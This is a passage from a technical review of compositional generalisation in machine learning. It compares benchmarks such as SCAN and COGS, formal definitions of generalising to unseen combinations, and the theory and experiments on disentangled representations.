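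A model can also pass a test by using a rule that works for little else. If its designers build in the assumption that any verb seen only in isolation behaves like "walk", it will pass add-jump, whatever its other abilities. Lake and Baroni warned that special mechanisms for copying or for initialising new words might solve SCAN without helping on other tasks. By 2020, according to Kim and Linzen, one architecture had solved all the SCAN splits that introduce a word in isolation, while progress on longer sequences remained minimal. The lexical cases in COGS have a similar weakness because they amount to filling in fixed templates, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes.

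Failures can also be specific to a benchmark. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the notation for logical formulas greatly affected COGS scores, so a model may be better at interpreting sentences than its score suggests.

### The case for held-out tests

A major practical advantage of held-out tests is that they apply to any model, including one whose function class nobody can describe. The five tests from Hupkes and colleagues measure only a model's behaviour and can be applied to other tasks that turn one sequence into another.

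Testers do not need to know the true generator of the data. SCAN, CFQ and COGS all come from artificial grammars, but *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the compound-divergence method to data that does not come from such a grammar. It finds atoms and compounds in the target outputs. In a geographical query, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and longest(river) is a compound. The only condition on atoms is that each appears at least once in training.

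A test can be useful even if its training data allow several answers. Hupkes and colleagues trained three architectures on the same data and measured systematicity scores from 0.53 to 0.72. The difference must therefore come from inductive bias, meaning the architectures and how they were trained. The add-jump split also revealed a failure that a random split did not.

### Measuring without a split

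Because of the problems with splits, Xu and colleagues do not use one. They show a language model all the combinations and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters with two possible values per letter, so there are 16 inputs. The output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, in which each letter determines four cells. This is an instance of Wiedemer and colleagues' formula with component functions and a composition function. A model that recognises the structure can write a program with eight short entries, one for each value of each letter, but a model that does not can still reproduce the outputs by listing all 16 grids.

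The method scores a program by the size of the table it contains. An entry costs one unit for each letter value and each cell value in it. The eight short entries cost 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 units, and the complete list costs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each grid that the program gets wrong adds another 20 units, the price of a full entry. If L is the total cost, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is

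C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

The program with eight entries scores 100 and the complete list scores 0. A program with eight entries and one wrong grid scores about 93. The idea is that a mapping is compositional to the extent that knowing the inputs shortens the description of the outputs.

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter determined one row of the grid, 27.3 when each letter determined a column, and 0.7 when the cells were assigned at random. GPT-4o scored 0 in all three arrangements. Yet the eight-entry program exists in every case. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easier because their cells stay together when the grid is written as text. Four models that received the random rule in plain language wrote correct programs at least 98 per cent of the time, so poor programming skills do not explain the low scores. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer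 ones may do better.

Because the model sees every combination, the data do not have to determine any missing answers, and leakage matters less. But the score no longer measures generalisation, and it depends on hand-written rules for converting programs into tables, which so far restricts the method to simple tasks. Xu and colleagues also ran a conventional test, in which models saw eight examples and had to produce the grids for unseen inputs. With one row per letter, Alibaba's Qwen-Max got every grid right, but its programs scored 46.7. When each letter determined a 2 × 2 block, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7 per cent of the grids right, but its programs scored 1.9. The two measures were not significantly correlated, so a low program score is poor evidence that a model will fail on new combinations.

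## Formal definitions of compositional generalisation

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) objects to defining generalisation by scores on held-out tests, because a model gets the same score whether it learned the rule or a substitute that happens to agree with the rule on the test set. Formal definitions instead specify a relation between training and test that a given model either satisfies or does not, independent of any benchmark. The main definitions concern the process that generates the data, the code inside the model, the steps of a computation, or a family of distributions.

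### Generators

For Wiedemer and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, compositionality is a property of the generator. With K components instead of two, their formula requires component functions φₖ: Zₖ → X̃ₖ and a composition function C: X̃₁ × … × X̃_K → X such that

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)) for every z in Z₁ × … × Z_K

Here Zₖ contains the possible values of component k, and X̃ₖ contains its intermediate results, such as a sprite on its own canvas. The component functions can differ, and so can the kinds of result they produce.

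Component coverage compares the training distribution P with the test distribution Q, one component at a time. Write P_k and Q_k for the distributions of component k alone. Then P has component coverage with respect to Q if

supp P_k = supp Q_k for every k

Taken literally, the equality is stricter than necessary. If training covered triangles of all sizes and the test used only small ones, the supports would differ even though training covered every test value. The training values only need to include the test values, which is how Wiedemer and colleagues describe the idea in words.

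The model f̂ receives the true latent variables. It generalises if fitting the training combinations is enough to fit the test combinations:

f̂ = f on supp P implies f̂ = f on supp Q

Wiedemer and colleagues prove this implication for models that share a known C with the generator, under further conditions on P. They point out that in language, C has to be learned.

### Codes

A learner that sees only images must also find the components. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, therefore define compositional generalisation through disentanglement. Let Z_supp be the training support, and let Zₖ now contain only the values that component k takes in it. The recombination set is

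Z_rec = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K

It always contains Z_supp. If K = 1, the two sets are equal and there is nothing to recombine, so the definition depends on how one divides the latent variables into components.

A model with decoder f̂ disentangles the latent variables on a set of combinations if there are a reordering π of the components and smooth, invertible functions h₁, …, h_K such that

f̂(h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_K(z_π(K))) = f(z)

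for every z in that set. The model generalises compositionally if this holds on Z_supp and also on Z_rec.

For the picture of two balls with heights z₁ and z₂, the code (−z₂, 2z₁) is acceptable because it only swaps the balls and rescales their heights. The code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) is not acceptable because each number depends on both balls, even though the code determines both heights.

A code can also be disentangled on the training images but not on new combinations of heights. Suppose that at least one ball is at height 0 in every training image, and that the encoder produces (z₁ + z₁z₂, z₂). The product z₁z₂ is zero in every training image, so the code gives the true heights. When both balls are at height 1, the code is (2, 1). The first number should still be 1, as it was when the first ball was at height 1 and the second at height 0.

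The error in this example is in the encoder, but the equation from Brady and colleagues constrains only the decoder. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer and colleagues define the same idea for an encoder and decoder together. The pair must reconstruct every image, and the encoder's output must have the form (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_K(z_π(K))) on all combinations. This requirement is stronger, and they found that a decoder can generate new combinations correctly while the encoder encodes images of them incorrectly. Their theorem therefore needs one condition for the decoder and another for the encoder.

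Both versions assume that f is smooth and invertible. This rules out images in which one object completely hides another, since the hidden object's latent variables would not affect the pixels. Strictly speaking, it also rules out discrete inputs such as words.

### Steps of a computation

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, describes a task as a graph of steps, each of which applies a function to earlier values. Li calls these functions components, but "modules" is a clearer name because they are not blocks of latent variables. A module always gives the same output for the same inputs, and a graph may use it several times. All sets are finite.

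A reference graph set describes how to solve the task, with one graph for each example. It must satisfy two conditions:

- It gives the correct output for every training and test example.
- Whenever a module receives certain inputs in a test example, the same module receives the same inputs in some training example.

The second condition is the counterpart of component coverage. The whole input is new, but every step is familiar.

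Li defines a model as enabling compositional generalisation if correct outputs on all training examples imply correct outputs on all test examples. The definition itself does not mention graphs or parts. A model that gives an incorrect output on any training example satisfies it trivially, so Li adds the assumption that training outputs are correct.

The main theorem states that a model provably enables compositional generalisation if and only if three conditions hold for some reference graph set. First, the model's graph must have the same structure as the reference, with a one-to-one correspondence between modules. Second, no intermediate value that the model computes on training data may represent two different true values. Third, the model must not represent the same true value by different intermediate values on that data. The second and third conditions together mean that each module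 passes on exactly the information the task needs.

Li's example has three binary inputs. The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The task is to compute z = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then y = z ⊕ x₃. Training includes six of the eight cases, and z is never shown. The correct answers to the unseen cases are in brackets.

| x₁x₂ | z | y if x₃ = 0 | y if x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
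| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | unseen (1) | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | unseen (0) | 1 |

Suppose a network has the right structure, with one module that turns x₁ and x₂ into a hidden value h and another that turns h and x₃ into y. If h takes four different values, one for each row, training never pairs the third row's value with x₃ = 0, so the second module's output for that pair could be anything. If h takes only two values, and these match z, the third row has the same h as the second. The second module has already learned to output 1 for this h with x₃ = 0, so the network answers the unseen case correctly.

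Too little information is also harmful. Without the training cases 001 and 011, the network could set h = x₂ and still fit the remaining four. It would then get both unseen cases wrong.

Li's experiment added noise to the hidden values of the network with the right structure and penalised large values, which pushes the network to merge values it does not need to distinguish. Over 25 runs, this network got every test case right. An ordinary network got every test case wrong, as did versions that lacked any one of the three conditions, although all of them fitted their training data perfectly.

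The proof that the conditions are sufficient works through a test example's graph from the inputs upwards. At each step, some training example has the same true inputs. Because true and model values match one-to-one, the model's inputs are also the same, so it gives the same output as it did in training.

To prove necessity, Li also assumes that if a model provably generalises, its modules have received all their test inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". The model's own graphs then form a reference graph set, and they match themselves, so the three conditions follow immediately. Li had the proof checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, but this does not show that the assumption is reasonable.

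The table of lit areas from the start of the report shows why the assumption matters. Its training outputs were 0, 2 and 3, and additivity implied that the missing output was 5. In a reference graph set, the last step of every test example also occurs in training, so its output must have occurred there too. If the area is a single output, no reference graph set can produce 5. Yet an additive model is guaranteed to output 5 if the true function is additive. Li's phrase about an equivalent condition allows for such cases, and Li mentions linear models as one, but does not define the phrase formally. The theorem therefore precisely characterises only models that reuse steps seen in training.

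Li also offers an alternative definition that makes the assumption unnecessary. It still requires correct test outputs, and also requires that every module in the model received its test inputs during training. Models that fit the training data satisfy this definition if and only if they meet the three conditions, and the word "provably" is no longer needed. The drawback is that compositional generalisation then depends partly on how the model computes its answers.

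### Families of distributions

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*, wanted a definition that did not depend on the type of task. They consider two concepts, a and b, such as the shape and size of an object. P_{a,b} is the distribution of examples with those values, and x is a single example, such as an image. The distributions are compositional if they meet two conditions:

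- Different pairs (a, b) never produce the same example.
- For any two pairs there is a one-to-one function T that turns examples of one pair into examples of the other and preserves their probabilities, so that P_{a₁,b₁}(x) = P_{a₂,b₂}(T(x)). If the pairs are the same, T changes nothing.

For images, T might change an object's shape and size but not its colour or position. The learner trains on some pairs and is tested on the rest. A problem is solvable if some learning algorithm, given unlimited data from the training pairs, has an error on the unseen pairs of the same order as the best achievable error on the hardest pair.

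The conditions on T are weak. Suppose that each pair produces three equally likely images. Any matching between the three images of one pair and the three of another preserves the probabilities, even if it changes colours and positions haphazardly. T for one change of shape need not resemble T for another, so a learner may see many pairs and learn nothing about the next. Fu and colleagues prove that no learning method outperforms the rest if all possible rules T count equally.

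For a positive result, they therefore assume that T splits into one change for a and another for b, which can be made in either order. They say that problems without this property have a "generative effect". They illustrate this with multiplication, where a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and each pair has only one example, the product a × b. Changing b from b₁ to b₂ adds a × (b₂ − b₁), which depends on a.

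However, the example does not work. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) both produce 6, which violates the first condition. One can also change b from b₁ to b₂ without knowing a, by multiplying the product by b₂/b₁. So whether two concepts interact can depend on how one writes the rule, just as the product in the small table became additive after taking logarithms.

### Compositional representations

Other work measures how compositional a representation is, whether or not it generalises. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from the traditional principle that the meaning of an expression is determined by its structure and the meanings of its parts. They object that any function satisfies this principle, including one that assigns meanings arbitrarily.

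Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let Z be a collection of vectors, such as a network's internal responses to many images. The shortest program for Z is assumed to describe each vector by a "sentence" of discrete symbols and then translate the sentences into vectors with a function f. If W is the set of sentences, the compositionality of Z is

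C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The denominator is the length of the program when the sentences are given. This is the length of f plus the length of the corrections for its errors. A representation scores highly if it can express a lot and f is simple.

With 10 words and three-word sentences, an arbitrary f needs a table of 1,000 entries. If each word has its own vector and f only joins three of them, 10 entries are enough. A second version of the definition uses sentences from a given language instead of the best possible ones. Elmoznino and colleagues applied it to artificial agents that had learned to communicate about objects. After ordinary training, the score was 1, the lowest possible, which means the sentences were arbitrary labels. The score rose when the experimenters repeatedly reset the agents and taught them the previous generation's sentences.

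C(Z) can be estimated but not computed exactly. It also favours discrete parts. A code of two continuous positions could be perfectly disentangled and still score poorly, because a finite set of symbols can only approximate it.

This definition does not involve a test set. Elmoznino and colleagues expect a simple f that fits well to extend to new sentences, but a good representation of familiar combinations does not guarantee this. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, even though they perform poorly on new combinations. It suggests that networks may form compositional representations only for the combinations they were trained on. The encoder for the two balls behaved this way. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also distinguishes compositional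 representations from compositional behaviour and notes that one does not always lead to the other.

In a later paper, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, criticise definitions that need someone to supply the parts, and they include the work of Wiedemer and colleagues among these. They measure how much new structure appears when two parts are put together. If m_x is the best model of the whole, in the sense of giving the shortest description, and m_a and m_b are the best models of the parts, the new structure is

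K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

For example, two pieces of code may each contain the same long block once. Turning the block into a reusable function shortens the combined program but would not shorten either piece alone, so the function is new structure. Two unrelated programs placed side by side score about zero. A picture of two unrelated shapes that do not overlap would presumably also score about zero, yet Wiedemer and colleagues treat it as the simplest case of composition. The two definitions therefore seem to capture different things. The later one still requires choosing where to divide the object, and the paper that proposes it leaves open which division is natural.

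### The definitions compared

| Definition | What is compositional | What is held fixed | What must match at test time | Do the model's internals count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: Wiedemer and colleagues | the generator f | f and the values of each component | the output, f̂(z) = f(z) | no, though their theorem requires a shared C |
| Code: Wiedemer and colleagues; Brady and colleagues | the model's code | f and the values of each component | the image, and the components up to order and re-description | the code counts, but not how the model computes it |
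| Graph: Li | the steps that solve the task | the modules and the inputs they can receive | the output | no |
| Graph, alternative version: Li | the steps that solve the task | the modules and the inputs they can receive | the output, with only familiar inputs to every module | yes |
| Distributions: Fu and colleagues | the family P_{a,b} | the rule T | an error close to the best achievable | no |
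| Complexity: Elmoznino and colleagues | a representation | nothing, as there is no training or test set | nothing | yes, they are what it measures |

The differences matter most in cases where intuition about compositionality is strong or where it gives out.

Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the generator-based definition allows the trivial decomposition, in which C is f itself and each φₖ returns its input unchanged. In the small table, C would then contain the value of the missing cell, so a learner that knows C already has the answer. If the learner does not know C, the decomposition places no restriction on that value.

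The code-based definitions do not mention C, but they allow any smooth, invertible generator, however its components interact. Brady and colleagues stress that success cannot be guaranteed at this level of generality. The training support may be only a curve, while the recombination set has as many dimensions as the latent space. Fu and colleagues' definition is similarly permissive because T can be an arbitrary matching. Li's reference graphs exclude the trivial decomposition, in which a single module computes all of f. That module's input would be the entire example, so the second condition would require every test example to occur in training. Under the complexity-based definition, relabelling f as C makes no difference because it does not shorten f's description.

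A lookup table with a separate entry for every combination satisfies the generator-based criterion and Li's first definition if its entries, including those for unseen combinations, happen to be correct. The code-based definitions would also accept a table that gave the right codes and images, because they do not restrict how a model produces them. Li discusses an extreme version, a network whose weights are correct before any training, and concedes that its existence makes it impossible to prove that other models must fail. Similarly, under Fu and colleagues' notion of solvability, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the correct function counts as a solution if such a function is available.

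Li's alternative definition excludes the table because its single module receives inputs that never occurred in training. The complexity-based definition gives the table a low score if the mapping has no shorter description. Identifiability rules out such luck without any need to inspect the model, because it is a property of a whole function class. The implication in the generator-based approach is a guarantee only when it holds for every model in a class, as in Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem.

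Idioms are harder to classify. "Kick the bucket" can mean to die or to strike a bucket with one's foot, depending on the context. In the generator-based definition, φₖ receives only its own component, so its output cannot depend on the context. C must therefore produce the idiomatic meaning, which the definition allows because C can be any function. If "kick" and "bucket" occur in training but the idiom does not, component coverage still holds, and the model is required to produce a meaning it could not have learned. The code-based definitions would require the same if they were extended to words.

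In Li's framework, whether a model can interpret an idiom in a new sentence depends on the training data. If the data included "Tom kicked the bucket" in a context that indicated death, a module that combines the phrase with the context can apply what it learned to a sentence about Mary. If the phrase never occurred in either sense, no graph can derive the idiomatic meaning from familiar steps. Fu and colleagues' definition allows idioms as long as suitable functions T exist, but they would presumably regard this one as a generative effect, because "bucket" changes what "kick" contributes. Under the complexity-based score, idioms are a matter of degree. A language with 100 verbs and 100 objects might need 200 entries if their meanings combine regularly, 201 with one idiom, and 10,000 if every phrase is idiomatic.

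If each word is a component, the generator-based and code-based definitions do not cover sentences longer than any in training, because K is fixed and the recombination set contains only new combinations of words in the existing positions. Fu and colleagues could treat length as a concept, and their definition does not require every length to occur in training. But T would have to match sentences of one length one to one with sentences of another, which is usually impossible for finite sets because there are usually more long sentences than short ones.

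Li's definition can cover inputs longer than those in training because a graph may reuse its modules. Adding two numbers digit by digit, for example, repeats a step that takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so the step has 200 possible inputs. Once training has covered all 200, a longer sum gives the step no new inputs. The model must also repeat its own module in the same way, so a network that processes the whole sum in one step does not meet the definition.

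The same analysis applies to SCAN. Li examines an earlier algorithm that gives each word one code for its role in the sentence and another for its action. When these codes contain no unnecessary information, "jump" has the same role code as "look", so the network handles "jump twice" like "look twice". The network can therefore pass the add-jump test. But the algorithm uses a separate module for each position in the output, and the modules for positions that never occurred in training remain untrained.

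Even where Li's conditions hold, the theorem covers only a finite list of longer sentences. Under the higher standard in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, a model must be correct on every new configuration, of any length, that the rules can produce. None of the definitions in the table requires this.

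## Why training data alone do not settle unseen combinations

However many examples they contain, training data that cover only some combinations of components do not determine the generator outside their support. If the examples are unlabelled images, the same data also do not determine what the components are. Either problem can occur without the other, so solving one does not solve the other.

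### A bump where there are no data

Suppose a picture shows two balls whose heights, z₁ and z₂, range from 0 to 1. Training covers all pictures except those with both balls above 0.5. The learner receives the true heights, so it doesn't have to find the components and only has to learn how the generator f turns the heights into a picture.

The unseen combination z* = (0.8, 0.8) is 0.3 away from the nearest training combination, so a circle of radius 0.25 around it contains no training data. Let s = ‖z − z*‖² / 0.25², which is 0 at the centre of the circle and 1 at its edge, and define

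B(z) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − s)) inside the circle, and B(z) = 0 elsewhere

This function is a smooth bump. It equals 1 at z* and flattens out so gradually towards the edge that all its derivatives exist everywhere. Now add the bump to f, multiplied by the difference between two pictures:

f̂(z) = f(z) + B(z) · (f(0.8, 0.2) − f(0.8, 0.8))

Both functions produce the same picture for every training combination, because B is zero there. At z*, f places both balls at 0.8, while f̂ places the second ball at 0.2. Replacing f(0.8, 0.2) with any other picture gives another function that fits the training data, and more data from the same distribution would not distinguish between these functions.

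Requiring smoothness does not exclude f̂. A penalty on derivatives at the training points does not exclude it either, because B and all its derivatives are zero there. Requiring invertibility would exclude this f̂, because it produces the same picture for (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), but would not exclude a version that adds a small enough fraction of the bump.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, state the condition that a function class F must meet to rule out such alternatives. As before, Z_supp is the training support and Z_rec the recombination set. Let h be any harmless change of the latent variables, which reorders the components and re-describes each one invertibly. Then for any two functions f₁ and f₂ in F,

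f₁(h(z)) = f₂(z) for all z in Z_supp implies f₁(h(z)) = f₂(z) for all z in Z_rec

If the learner knows the latent variables, h changes nothing, and the condition reduces to the earlier one for identifiability, applied to every recombination at once. The class of all smooth invertible functions fails this condition because it contains both f and f with a small bump added.

The size of a class does not determine whether it passes. The class containing only f and f̂ fails with just two members, while the class of additive functions on the two-by-two table of lit areas passes even though it is infinite.

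### No free lunch

One might still hope for a learning method that copes with unseen combinations in general, without a restricted class. The theorem from Fu and colleagues rules this out if all composition rules T count equally. Each possible T is one problem, and a learned function implies a rule of its own, T̃. For any two learning methods with function spaces of the same size, the theorem states that

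Σ Pr(T̃ = T | method 1) = Σ Pr(T̃ = T | method 2)

where both sums run over all possible rules T, and each method trains on data that T generated. The proof assumes that both methods fit the training pairs perfectly and that different learned functions imply different rules. It also assumes that the function space contains an error-free function for every possible rule.

Fu and colleagues argue by induction on the number of training pairs, but a small table shows the idea more directly. Suppose a table has four cells, each containing a digit, and a learner has seen three of them. Ten rules fit what it has seen, one for each possible digit in the last cell. The learner receives the same data under all ten, so its probability of giving each answer does not depend on which rule is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so its chance of being right, averaged over the ten rules, is 1 in 10. A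 method that prefers the additive answer does no better on this average than one that always answers 7.

The result depends on the equal weights. If additive rules are more common in practice than haphazard ones, a method that prefers them will do better. The sum also counts only exact recovery of the rule, so a nearly right answer adds nothing to it.

The theorem also depends on an assumption about the function space, which Fu and colleagues consider weak because the function spaces of neural networks are usually very large. But a class restricted to additive functions violates this assumption, so the theorem does not contradict the guarantees available for such classes. Fu and colleagues conclude that a method needs information about the specific task.

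### Rotating the latent variables

Even if training covers every combination, unlabelled images may not reveal the components. In independent component analysis, the classical version of this problem, the goal is to recover statistically independent sources from their mixtures. This is possible if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. Lachapelle and colleagues cite this result as the reason later work added further assumptions.

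A short construction shows why independence is such a weak clue. Take any two observed quantities X₁ and X₂ with a joint density, and compute

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The first number, u₁, is the percentile of x₁. The second, u₂, is the percentile of x₂ among observations with the same x₁. Since u₂ is uniformly distributed for every value of x₁, u₁ and u₂ are independent, whether or not they are related to the true sources. Starting with X₂ instead generally gives a different independent pair.

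Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result in which every false latent variable depends on every true one. The case of normal distributions is the easiest to follow. Let z₁ and z₂ now be the heights of the two balls relative to the middle of the picture, and let them be independent with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is proportional to

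exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from (0, 0), so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

which are again independent and standard normal. Now define a second generator that undoes the rotation before it draws the picture:

f′(w₁, w₂) = f((w₁ − w₂)/√2, (w₁ + w₂)/√2)

The generators f and f′ produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. In the first model, each latent variable moves one ball. In the second, raising w₁ lifts both balls, and raising w₂ lifts one and lowers the other. A learner trained only on pictures has no evidence favouring either model, and a code that is disentangled under one model is entangled under the other.

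For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each latent variable to its percentile and then to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. They rotate the result and reverse the two conversions. For example, if both heights are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.84) becomes roughly (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, and infinitely many rotations would work. The theorem assumes independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence. It also assumes that f′ is an admissible generator, so suitable restrictions on the generator can make the theorem inapplicable.

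A wrong choice of components also changes what counts as a recombination. Suppose that both heights range from −1 to 1 in training and that a learner uses w₁ and w₂ as its code. Each can reach √2 in training. Setting both to √2 combines code values that each occurred in training, but it corresponds to heights of 0 and 2, so the learner has to extrapolate to a height outside the training range.

The two examples with balls show that identifying the heights and determining the pictures for unseen combinations are separate problems. Normally distributed heights cover every combination, yet the pictures do not identify the heights. In the earlier example, the learner was given the heights, but the training data did not determine the picture at the unseen combination (0.8, 0.8).

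### Disentangled models on held-out combinations

According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), researchers initially hypothesised that disentangled representations would support compositional generalisation in vision. Early experiments gave this some support, but later ones showed that the effect was not robust.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis with variational autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder are trained together while the distribution of the codes is kept close to a simple one. One of their two datasets, dSprites, contains black-and-white images of a single shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They divided each of these five latent variables into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations,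 and removed one combination from training. All the models could reconstruct the missing images, whether or not their codes were disentangled. The missing images were very similar to some that remained, so the models may have needed only to interpolate.

A harder test excluded all images with squares in the right half, about a sixth of the dataset, from training. The training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Every model failed to draw squares on the right, regardless of how disentangled its codes were. Models with entangled codes tended to put a blob in the correct place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

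Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true latent variables. This decoder received a perfectly disentangled code for every combination, seen and unseen, but still could not draw the missing squares. Its errors therefore cannot come from a failure to separate the components. They show that the training data do not determine the function outside the training support, as did the sprite experiment at the start of the report.

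A second study, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), examined where the encoder puts unseen combinations. The researchers needed highly disentangled codes, which unsupervised training does not reliably produce, so they gave each model two images and an instruction to replace one property of the first, such as its shape, with that of the second. The model had to do this by swapping parts of the two codes. The models they examined most closely typically scored above 0.95 for disentanglement, where 1 is perfect.

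These models also failed on held-out combinations in three datasets. They usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, for example drawing an ellipse instead of a square. In two of the datasets, the encoder mapped the unseen images to codes that overlapped with those of familiar combinations. In the third, the codes shifted less but varied more. Disentanglement on the training images did not carry over to the new ones.

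Schott and colleagues tested the reverse direction, recovering the latent variables from images. Their composition splits resemble the L-shaped support described earlier. In MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic finger, two of the latent variables have 40 positions each. The training set contained the images with at least one of these variables in its first six positions, about 28 per cent of the dataset, and the test set contained the rest. The table gives R² for five of the 17 methods, with a random split of MPI3D for comparison. The dSprites results come from a version of the dataset that leaves out rotations that look identical.

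| Method | Training signal | dSprites, composition | Shapes3D, composition | MPI3D, composition | MPI3D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | unlabelled images | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| SlowVAE | pairs of images that differ slightly | 0.59 | 0.97 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network | true latent variables | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| CoordConv | true latent variables | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
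| DenseNet | true latent variables | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The first two methods learn a code, and a small network trained on labels then reads the latent variables from it. The other three receive the true latent variables throughout training, so they have no trouble identifying the components. They also do almost perfectly on a random split of about the same size, so a simple shortage of images does not explain the results on the composition split of MPI3D, where none of the 17 methods scored above 0.49.

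Shapes3D was much easier than MPI3D. It shows an object in the middle of a coloured room, and Schott and colleagues suggest that a network can read most of the latent variables from fixed places in the image. In MPI3D, the network has to find the robotic finger before it can tell the colour of the object at its tip. A version of MPI3D with synthetic images gave similar results, so real photographs were probably not the main difficulty.

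Schott and colleagues also trained the small reading network directly on the true latent variables, and it scored above 0.99 on every split. A code that stayed disentangled on the test images would therefore have solved the task, but the methods they tested did not produce one.

All these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Brady and colleagues found in 2026 that encoders trained from scratch still often failed on new combinations in realistic synthetic images, and that improving them required pretraining on larger datasets.

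### Does the worst case matter?

However, training does not pick at random from all functions that fit the data, and gradient descent is very unlikely to produce a bump only where there are no data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, because real generators may have structure that a learner can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. The near-perfect scores on Shapes3D show that networks can recombine latent variables even without a guarantee that they will.

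This is a good reason not to read the theorems as predictions of failure, but it replaces a claim about the data with a claim about the learner's inductive bias, and that claim needs its own support. "Networks prefer simple functions" is not specific enough, because the additive answer (5) and the multiplicative answer (11) in the table of lit areas both come from simple rules. The preference also has to suit the generator. Locatello and colleagues similarly say that disentanglement requires inductive biases on both the models and the data.

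In the experiments, performance depended heavily on that match. CoordConv, which gives a convolutional network each pixel's coordinates, raised the score on dSprites from 0.53 to 0.99 with the same training data, but on MPI3D it scored slightly below the ordinary network.

Different networks can also share a bias towards the wrong answer. In a separate test of extrapolation, Schott and colleagues compared the predictions of different architectures for values beyond the training range. On three datasets, any two models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.57 with each other but a negative correlation with the true values.

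Preferences can also vary between training runs. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained on average 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, so even if some runs converge to the right components, a user may not know which ones.

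Brady and colleagues distinguish two ways to control what a model does outside its training data. One is to restrict the model explicitly, through its architecture or a penalty, and the other is to rely on the implicit effects of optimisation. With an explicit restriction, one can at least try to prove that the model class meets the condition on unseen combinations. Relying on optimisation requires a theory of what training favours, or experiments on the kind of generator and gap in question.

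## Guarantees when the rule of combination is known

The problem is easiest when the learner receives the true latent variables and knows the composition function C, because it then has to learn only the component functions. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case. The generator and the model share C, but their component functions, φ_k and φ̂_k, may differ.

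The theorem states that if f̂ = f on the support of the training distribution P, then f̂ = f on the support of the test distribution Q, under four assumptions:

- C and the component functions are differentiable, and the output of C changes at a limited rate when its inputs change. Strictly, this excludes latent variables with only a few separate values, such as a list of shapes.
- P has component coverage.
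- P has sufficient support, which means roughly that the training examples together reveal every part of every component.
- For at least one training combination p⁰, the true and learned component functions give the same intermediate results, φ(p⁰) = φ̂(p⁰).

### Seeing every pixel of a hidden shape

Suppose the circle lies in front of the triangle and the two have similar positions in every training image, so the circle always hides part of the triangle. Even if every version of the triangle occurs in training, the images contain no information about the hidden pixels, which a new combination may uncover. To fill them in, a learner needs several images of the same triangle with the circle in different places, so that each pixel of the triangle is visible in at least one of them.

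The formal condition uses the Jacobian ∂C/∂φ_k, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when one entry of component k's intermediate result changes slightly. For a given value of component k, let P′ be a finite set of training combinations that contain this value. P has sufficient support if one can choose P′ for every value of every component so that

rank Σ ∂C/∂φ_k (φ(p)) = M, summing over all p in P′

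where M is the number of entries in the intermediate result. If the triangle's canvas had only two pixels and the circle covered the second, the Jacobian would be the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0), which has rank 1. An image in which the circle covers the first pixel gives diag(0, 1). The sum has rank 2, so the two images together are enough.

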